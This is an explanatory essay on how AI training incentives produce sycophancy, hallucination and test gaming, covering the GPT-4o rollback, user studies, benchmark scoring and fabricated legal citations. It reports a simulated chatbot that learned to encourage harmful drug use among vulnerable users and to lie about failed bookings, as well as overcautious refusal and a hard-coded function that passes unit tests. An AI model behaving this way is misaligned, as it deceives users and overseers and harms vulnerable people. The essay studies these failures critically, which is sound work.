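The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. To update a model, OpenAI's engineers first train it on examples of good replies written by people or other models. They then give it prompts, score its replies with several reward signals, and adjust it to make high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves.

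The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had collected these ratings for a couple of years, and the software developer Simon Willison was surprised that this seemed to be their first such use (Willison 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which shares its title with OpenAI's account). However, OpenAI's first account suggests that the ratings had already played some part in training, so the new element may have been a separate signal with its own weight.

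A small example shows how such a weight can change the model's behaviour. OpenAI has not published its formula, so suppose it takes a weighted average:

score = (1 − w) × main signal + w × predicted rating

A user asks about a plan to put their savings into a café, and the model drafts two replies (all figures are invented).

| Reply | Main signal | Predicted rating | Score if w = 0 | Score if w = 0.1 | Score if w = 0.25 |
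|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why the café would lose money | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.725 |
| Praises the plan | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The honest reply wins until ratings make up a fifth of the score. In general, the two replies tie when

w = a / (a + b)

where a is the honest reply's lead on the main signal (here 0.1) and b is the flattering reply's lead on ratings (here 0.4). If the main signal barely distinguished the replies, with a lead of only 0.02, a weight of about 5 per cent on ratings would be enough to reverse the result. Ratings therefore have most influence where the other signals have least to go on, as in personal advice, which has no answer key. Training then enlarges the effect, because each round makes the winning kind of reply more common, however narrowly it won.

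The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher training data. OpenAI had tested these changes separately, and each had looked beneficial, but separate tests can mislead. Suppose two changes each have the same effect as a weight of 0.12 on ratings. With either one alone, the honest reply still scores higher, but together they amount to 0.24, and the flattering reply scores higher.

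OpenAI was more certain about the behaviour than about its causes. In its first account, it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its second, it more cautiously gave an "early assessment" that each change may have contributed. It believed the changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. Neither account reports a test in which engineers left out one change at a time to measure how much each mattered.

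### A launch against the testers' advice

Before a launch, OpenAI runs its models on fixed sets of questions ("offline" tests), checks them for safety, has experienced staff talk to them, and tries them on a small number of users in an A/B test. The April update did well on the offline tests, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the staff who tested the model said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although it had discussed the risk for some time and its Model Spec discouraged it. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

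OpenAI's A/B tests compare versions of a model by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well in tests that count them, whether or not it helps anyone. Passi and Barocas warned of the same problem with labels.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had built many candidate versions and kept a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH did best in the A/B test. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the team that ran ChatGPT had come to treat the share of people who returned each day or week as an important measure.

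The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI overruled a specific objection about sycophancy, not just general unease.

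OpenAI had reason to trust the A/B test. A few employees' impressions are weak evidence against the preferences of many users, and a company can also go wrong by letting its staff's taste override its customers'. But before deciding, OpenAI could have measured the behaviour that worried its testers. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

How much people use a model can shape it even if no reward signal includes usage. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* compares an A/B test to a step of training, because somebody proposes a change to the model and the company keeps it only if more users come back. This selection is far slower than training, since OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. However, it can favour flattery that no engineer intended, and each change the company keeps reaches every user.

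OpenAI's spokesperson told the reporters that the company pays attention to whether users return because it "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". But in a month-long study of 981 people and a survey of more than 4,000 that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. As with companion apps, this correlation doesn't prove that the chatbot caused the harm, but it makes frequent use poor evidence that ChatGPT helps people.

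### Four days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". More seriously, OpenAI found that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

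The previous version, a March update known as GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that more than one recent update had left ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI returned to GG to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default until August.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died, and some of the families have sued. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't account for most of these cases. They are more relevant to the versions of ChatGPT that ran for months without raising public alarm.

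### Training on the ratings of simulated users

The incident can't show how much the ratings mattered, because several things changed at once. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already isolated the effect of ratings in a simulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to write more like it had in the best-rated conversations and less like it had in the worst-rated ones.

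Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave it good ratings for supporting them, so it learned to encourage them. In another, users asked for help with a booking but could not see that the booking tool had failed. They disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip.

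Many people would mark down a therapist who encouraged their drug habit, so Williams and colleagues ran the therapy setting again with only 2 per cent of users rewarding such replies. The model learned to recognise these users from hints in their background, such as signs that they were gullible or dependent. It encouraged drug use only with them and gave everyone else sensible advice.

Harm to so few people is easy to miss. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have about a 13 per cent chance (0.98 to the power of 100) of seeing none from these users, and a tester who behaved like an ordinary customer would never see the problem. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect it, because in the 2 per cent case the model scored the same as before training.

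The researchers tried two defences. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data improved the benchmark scores but did little to prevent harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then discouraged people from booking, which is harder to detect.

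Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward bad replies, so their experiment shows how training on such ratings changes a model, but not how many real people give them. The models were small by today's standards, though the result held for a larger one, Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Nobody has shown that ChatGPT singled out vulnerable users. But its memory could supply the kind of hints that the chatbot in the experiment used, so testing it only with new accounts would be a mistake.

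### Flattery learned before any ratings

Ratings aren't the only source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) studied three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The stages include pre-training on general text, fine-tuning on example replies, and preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Three sycophancy tests measured whether each copy dropped a correct answer when challenged, echoed the user's opinions, or protected the user's self-image when giving advice.

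After fine-tuning, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92 per cent of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest late increase came in a separate final stage of OLMo 3's training, which rewarded answers a program could check. The model's score for echoing opinions rose from 81.8 to 93.5 per cent in that stage.

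This weakens the common explanation that chatbots flatter people because people reward flattery. Yang and colleagues point instead to the example replies that developers choose for fine-tuning. But the three models learned their preferences from fixed, published data sets, and none of them received ongoing ratings from the users of a live product. An inherited tendency also can't by itself explain why ChatGPT became noticeably more sycophantic between one update and the next. Most plausibly, GPT-4o already tended to flatter users before the April changes, and those changes weakened a restraint on that tendency. A developer who removed the ratings signal would still have a fairly sycophantic model.

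### What affirmation does to people

Flattery matters more if it changes how people act. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common flattery was in 11 leading models. They gave the models requests for advice and descriptions of harmful acts, and counted how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49 per cent more often than people did. Some of the requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts in which other members had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models took the poster's side in 51 per cent of them.

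They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own for eight rounds with a chatbot that was either critical or about as affirming as commercial models. The table shows how much the affirming version shifted people's answers, in points on a seven-point scale.

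| Experiment | Felt they were in the right | Willing to repair the conflict | Quality of the reply | Would use the source again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, reply said to come from AI or a person (801 people) | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

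People who received affirming replies were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or change. They also rated the replies more highly, and many described the chatbot as "objective" or "fair". A reward signal based on such ratings would favour affirming replies, and so would an A/B test that counted returning users.

The live chat's effects on people's sense of being right and their willingness to repair the conflict were less than half as large as those in the first experiment. Participants reported only what they intended to do, and they did so right after the chat. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore show that an affirming chatbot is worse than a critical one, but not whether it is worse than no chatbot.

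On a different kind of question, a sycophantic chatbot may be better than none. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then chatted with an ordinary chatbot, chatted with one told to be more sycophantic, or had no chat.

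The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, it narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 SD, about a fifth of the gap's size without a chat. People also became more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 per cent expected the gap to widen. Conlon and Schwardmann think that users expect some flattery, discount it, and still learn from the facts and counterarguments. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the benefit almost disappeared.

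Both studies can be right, because an investment question has facts that a chatbot can supply, whereas in a quarrel the chatbot has only one person's account. Both studies also found that extra affirmation made the advice worse.

The two studies seem to disagree about what users like, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. But that chatbot flattered more than any of the 102 commercial models they tested, while the affirming chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' live chat was about as affirming as commercial ones. Perhaps people like a moderate amount of flattery and dislike getting much more or less than that. If so, competition for users would prevent flattery as excessive as ChatGPT's in April 2025, but it wouldn't remove moderate flattery.

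### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its second account, OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests look good;
- add sycophancy tests to the launch process and improve its other offline and A/B tests;
- test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
- give more weight to staff who try out a model by hand;
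- let some volunteers use an "alpha" version before launch;
- announce small updates too, along with their known limitations.

In its first account, OpenAI had already promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback and to let users choose among several personalities.

The clearest evidence of change is that by the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI was measuring sycophancy both offline and in A/B tests, which it had not done in April. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, a report on the model's abilities and risks, lists less sycophancy among GPT-5's improvements, and *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary, quotes the results. In the offline test, which used a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main version. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common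 among paying users. The figures come from OpenAI's own tests, though, and they don't show whether a bad score would stop a launch.

In October OpenAI released another update after consulting more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports 65 to 80 per cent fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards in sensitive conversations, and introduces a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot. Outside experts whom Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed agreed that GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o, but one, the Stanford psychiatrist Nina Vasan, said it could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation.

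The commercial pressure continued. That same month, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and pointed them to a memo with a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

### How sycophantic are current models?

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Every model offered more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. Gubailovsky (2026), in a Russian article for TechInsider, reports on a Stanford study that repeated 50 well-known tests of language models' quirks on 20 models released between 2024 and 2026. Nearly half of the quirks had practically disappeared in newer models, but sycophancy had grown stronger. The two studies used different prompts and definitions,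 so their trends need not match, but both found that sycophancy persists.

A developer can still get a reassuring result by choosing an easy test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) used older kinds of sycophancy test on four recent models, and 22 of 24 results were zero. It then tested one of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, for social sycophancy, which includes unduly protecting the user's self-image. On posts whose writers Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, the model accepted the writer's framing half the time. With only ten prompts, that rate is very uncertain, though clearly above zero.

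The amount of social pressure matters too. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) covers dementia care, where a well-meant measure may involve deceiving the patient. The researchers asked AI for advice at five levels of social pressure and scored the replies against seven quality criteria.

| Social pressure | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
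| Level 1 (lowest) | 7.0 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Level 2 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Level 3 | 6.4 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Level 4 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Level 5 (highest) | 4.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

All four models did worst at the highest level, so a test that stopped at the fourth level would have missed their worst replies. At the highest level, Mistral Large mostly helped carry out the plan without mentioning the deception or any alternative.

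Testers should also use the product that customers use. Researchers usually test a model through its API, an interface for programmers, because large tests are easier to run and control that way. But the amount of flattery can differ between the API and the chat app, according to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026). A launch test run in the app, with memory switched on and a persistent user, would better match how people used GPT-4o.

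### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested. Surge AI, a company that evaluates models, wrote that some found GPT-4o more personable and engaging, and GPT-5 stiff and robotic. Others told OpenAI that they felt as if they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon gave paying customers access to GPT-4o again, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

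These users had a reasonable complaint. Somebody who is ill or lonely may benefit from a kind tone, and OpenAI had withdrawn without warning a product they relied on. OpenAI was also worried by their attachment, and estimated that 0.15 per cent of users, about 1.2 million people at the time, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Someone who strongly wants to keep a chatbot may be benefiting from it, depending on it too much, or both.

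In October 2025 OpenAI made ChatGPT's tone warmer again and let customers choose a personality such as "friendly" or "candid", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. This could satisfy many of those who missed GPT-4o without bringing back its faults, because a chatbot can be kind to users and still tell them they owe someone an apology. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, endorsing people's behaviour affected whether they thought they were right or wanted to make amends, but a warm tone made no significant difference. Running the same sycophancy tests on each personality is an easy way to check whether ChatGPT's "friendly" setting still tells users when they are in the wrong.

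## Tests that reward language models for guessing

Developers judge their models by benchmarks as well as by users' ratings. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. Users, however, need to be told when a model doesn't have the answer, so that they can look elsewhere. If it instead gives a confident, plausible falsehood, which researchers call a hallucination, they may repeat it in an essay or a legal brief.

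### Errors that come from imitating text

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to two stages of training. Some errors arise in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Later training could teach the model to decline to answer when it is unsure, but the errors persist because the usual grading favours guessing. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

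In the first example in "Why Language Models Hallucinate," Adam Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Pretraining would produce such errors even if the text contained no mistakes. The proof uses the model as a judge of statements:

1. Mix true statements from the training text with an equal number of random false ones. Accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/F, where F is the number of possible false statements.
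2. Suppose this rule accepts a share a of the false statements. Each of them has a probability above 1/F, so together they make up at least a share a of what the model writes.
3. Suppose the rule also rejects a share r of the true statements. In a well-calibrated model, low-probability statements make up the same share of the model's output as of its training text, which is r. Nearly all of that output is false, because false statements vastly outnumber true ones.
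4. The model's error rate is therefore at least about a + r. The judge's error rate is (a + r)/2, so the model makes errors at least about twice as often as the judge does.

A model has no way to judge facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, unless it has seen them. Statisticians estimate how much a sample has missed from the share of items that appear in it exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent, is

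error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of facts that appear once, W is the number of wrong answers to each question (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. With s = 0.2, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the bound is 18 per cent. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears often. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already proved a simpler version, which left out questions and the option of answering "I don't know".

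Other errors come from a model's weaknesses. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in steps before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Models also repeat false claims from their training text.

Hallucinations are not inevitable in a finished product. A simple program could look up answers in a database, do sums with a calculator and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, though it would be much less useful than a chatbot.

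### The price of a wrong answer

Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions and have a 30 per cent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Model A declines to answer those 400. Model B guesses, and gets 120 right and 280 wrong. Under the usual grading, which counts only correct answers, A scores 600 and B 720, so a leaderboard puts B first.

A penalty for wrong answers can reverse this. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and "I don't know" earns 0, then an answer with a probability p of being right is worth on average

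p − c(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). Without a penalty, any chance of being right makes it worth answering. A tester who wants models to answer only when their confidence exceeds a threshold t should charge

c = t/(1 − t)

| Confidence threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Value of a guess with a 30% chance | Value of an answer with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (usual grading) | 0 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
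| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

With a threshold of 0.75, model A would still score 600, but model B would score 720 − 3 × 280, or −120. (Kalai and colleagues print a cost of 2 for this threshold. Their own formula gives 3, and a cost of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds.)

Some school and university entrance exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the confidence threshold for answering in each question's instructions. If the penalty is hidden, a harsh one favors models that answer cautiously and a mild one favors models that answer more readily, so developers would argue about which penalty is fair. If it is stated, one model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers.

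"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined how ten popular benchmarks treat uncertainty. Nine marked every answer right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". These included the question sets GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, and SWE-bench, which grades code with automated tests. The exception was WildBench, where a language model rates replies on a ten-point scale. Saying "I don't know" can earn some points there, but possibly fewer than a passable reply that contains a hallucination. Language models also grade answers in several of the other benchmarks, and they may accept a convincing bluff as correct.

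The survey shows that the incentive exists, but not how strongly it affects training. OpenAI's data on GPT-4 provide some indirect evidence of an effect. On multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers use a reward signal to shape the model. But developers also use people's preferences as a reward at that stage, so benchmarks may not be the cause.

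### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a benchmark that does penalise wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six areas, including law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). When the benchmark came out, all but three of the models tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

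One of its measures is what the company calls the hallucination rate:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, which also include those it declined or answered only in part. Leading models differ widely on this rate. In the table, "effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

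| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% | October 2026 |

The first figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* and the others from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The effort setting may matter too, since Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Gemini 4 Carbon a rate of only 4 per cent at medium effort.

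Readers can easily mistake the 59 per cent rate for the share of all answers that are wrong. The rate does not measure how much a model knows, as three hypothetical models show.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows a lot, often guesses | 80% | 12% | 8% | 60% | 13% |
| Knows little, seldom guesses | 20% | 4% | 76% | 5% | 17% |
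| Declines everything | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | None given |

The second model has a far lower hallucination rate than the first, but its answers are less trustworthy. Someone reading an answer can't tell whether the question is one the model fails, so the last column is closer to what they need to know.

Real models show the same pattern. According to Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate in September 2026, at 1 per cent. By December Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones). It answered 79 per cent of questions correctly and had a net score of 67, so it answered about 12 per cent wrongly. That implies a hallucination rate of roughly 57 per cent (12 of the 21 per cent it did not answer correctly), close to that of GPT-6.2 Astra.

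The rate also counts all wrong answers equally, whether they concern a film or a medicine. The benchmark tests only knowledge stored in the model, so a chatbot that can search the web may make fewer errors in daily use.

### Invented cases in court

Like a birthday, a legal citation has a format that is easy to imitate, but there is no pattern for predicting which names, volume and page belong together. Many cases also appear only rarely in a model's training text.

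In 2023 two lawyers in New York filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The judge in the case, *Mata v. Avianca*, imposed a $5,000 penalty. He wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Booth (2025) reported in *Lawyers warned over use of AI after fake case law cited* that 18 of the claimant's 45 citations in an £89 million claim against Qatar National Bank were fictitious.

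In June 2025 the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, also cited two non-existent cases in papers opposing two people's appeals against extradition. It repeated them in a later submission, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1603*. A junior barrister questioned the citations internally shortly before the appellants questioned them too. The CPS told the High Court that generative AI may have produced the cases but that "the operative cause was human error", because nobody had verified them (judgment quoted in Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*). Managers then reviewed 78 cases handled by the same lawyer and found no similar problems.

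The High Court decided that the fake cases made no difference to the appeals, but two people facing extradition still had to deal with invented law from a tool they had not chosen. Elsewhere, invented law has ended up in the decisions themselves. A database kept by Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, lists a criminal case in Georgia in which both a prosecutor and a judge relied on fabricated or misrepresented cases. The state's Supreme Court cancelled the trial court's order in May 2026 and sent the case back. A court in Québec annulled an arbitrator's award because it rested on authorities that did not exist.

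*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin's database contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. Many of the cases ended in a warning.

The number of cases seems to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, and largely credits better models and tools for the decline. But he also adds older decisions to the database. It held about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Subtracting the 2026 figures from the current total leaves 944, so he has apparently added more than 200 older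 decisions since then. Later additions may also raise the counts for recent quarters and erase part of the decline.

Charlotin doesn't think the problem is major: "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." Courts handle an enormous number of filings, and most of these cases came to light before they could mislead a judge. But the database can't include fakes that nobody noticed, and nobody knows how many there are.

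The burden falls heavily on people without lawyers, who accounted for 885 of the 1,492 American entries in October 2026, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Hicks notes that people often represent themselves because they can't get a lawyer. They may be less able to check a citation, so they would benefit most from a chatbot that reports when it has found no suitable case.

Judges hold lawyers responsible for checking AI research. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court of England and Wales compared relying on such research to relying on a trainee's work, which a lawyer must also check. This is a reasonable rule for professionals, and they need to follow it even when they buy a specialist tool. Legal research systems that look up real documents before answering still hallucinated in 17 to 33 per cent of tests, according to research cited in UNC Law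 Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

### Have penalties changed how models behave?

Kalai and colleagues doubted that new hallucination tests would help much if the main benchmarks kept rewarding guesses. They wanted penalties for wrong answers in the rankings that developers already compete on. Artificial Analysis has partly done this by including AA-Omniscience among the nine tests in its main ranking, the Intelligence Index. The test's net score adds one point for a right answer and deducts one for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5. The company's version of a legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, now gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

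A developer can climb a prominent ranking by making its model guess less. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) attributes the model's gains partly to fewer hallucinations. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51 per cent, down from 92 per cent, while its accuracy rose only modestly. Most of that improvement must have come from declining to answer or giving partial answers more often, rather than from answering more questions correctly.

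The timing is consistent with penalties having changed training, but scores can't show what the engineers did. The improvement may not last, since GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59 per cent two months later. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions from the benchmark in October.

Training experiments provide more direct evidence that the scoring rule matters. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had models state a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer. The reward was 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. A model with a 30 per cent chance of being right earns 0.09 on average if it states 30 per cent, and −0.4 if it states 100 per cent. Compared with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, this reward made the stated confidence much more reliable without reducing accuracy, so users still get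 the model's best guess and can better judge how likely it is to be right.

### What grading cannot explain

Benchmarks alone do not easily explain the gap between Google's models and the others. The leading companies all compete on much the same public tests, yet their models' hallucination rates in the autumn of 2026 ranged from 4 to 59 per cent. Grading answers only as right or wrong may push every developer towards building models that guess, but some have evidently resisted that pressure.

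Other incentives could encourage guessing. A company that judges its chatbot by ratings or return visits may find that users prefer a confident answer to an honest refusal. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to hide failed bookings because users disliked hearing about errors.

The threshold rule also assumes that a model's confidence reflects its accuracy. A penalty can't stop a model from giving a wrong answer when it is 95 per cent confident, as may happen when it miscounts letters. Better reasoning fixed that error for DeepSeek. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) looks for the cause of guessing inside the network, in the mechanism that determines whether a model answers or abstains. This explanation and Kalai and colleagues' argument could both be true, because training has to produce the tendency to guess through some mechanism.

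Web search is another partial remedy. It can supply a fact that the model never learned, but if the search finds nothing, right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess.

### When models decline too often

A penalty that is too high also makes a model less useful. At a confidence threshold of 0.9, a model should decline a question that it has an 80 per cent chance of answering correctly. Somebody trying to remember an actor's name would want the answer anyway, but somebody asking about a dose of medicine might not. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error could do, but consider this impractical because the harm differs between tasks and users.

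The hallucination rate can fall simply because a model has become too cautious. The invented model answered 80 per cent of questions correctly and 12 per cent wrongly, and declined 8 per cent. If its developer made it so cautious that it also declined questions it used to get right, amounting to 30 per cent of the test, its hallucination rate would fall from 60 to 24 per cent (12 out of 50), although it would give exactly as many wrong answers as before. The net score would show the problem, because it would fall from 68 to 38.

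By that measure, a model can guess rarely and still give useful answers. Gemini 4 Carbon led AA-Omniscience in October with a hallucination rate of 11 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2 has since taken the lead while guessing far more often, so a model can also earn a high net score by knowing more. Neither result shows how many questions the models declined but would have got right. Testers could find out by asking each model those questions again and requiring an answer.

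Besides guessing or refusing to answer, a model can leave out a doubtful detail, ask what the user means or give a less precise answer. Kalai's birthday is in the autumn, and a chatbot that had learned only the season could have given that. But a benchmark that accepts only the exact date would give that reply no more credit than a wrong one.

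## Coding agents graded by automated tests

A coding agent is a language model that can read a software project's files, edit them and run programs. Developers train and compare these agents largely with unit tests, which run a piece of code on chosen inputs and check the outputs. Unit tests are cheap and quick to run, and flattery doesn't affect their results, but they cover only the behavior that someone thought to test.

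### How a passing test becomes the objective

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how companies train the leading agents on tasks from real software projects. The agent receives a copy of the project and a task, such as fixing a reported bug, and makes many separate attempts at editing the code. A program runs tests on each attempt and rewards every attempt that passes.

The person who asked for the change needs code that passes the tests and also does what they asked on every input, keeps attackers out, leaves the rest of the project working, and is readable enough for other programmers to change later.

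Suppose a shop wants a function that charges £4 for delivery, or nothing on orders of £50 or more. There are two tests: delivery should cost £4 on a £20 order and nothing on an £80 order. This code passes both:

```python
def delivery_charge(order_total):
    if order_total == 80:
        return 0
    return 4
```

The table compares it with a more innocent mistake, code that makes delivery free only on orders of more than £50.

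| Order | Tested? | Charge the shop wanted | Code written for the tests | Code with "more than £50" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | Yes | £4 | £4 | £4 |
| £80 | Yes | £0 | £0 | £0 |
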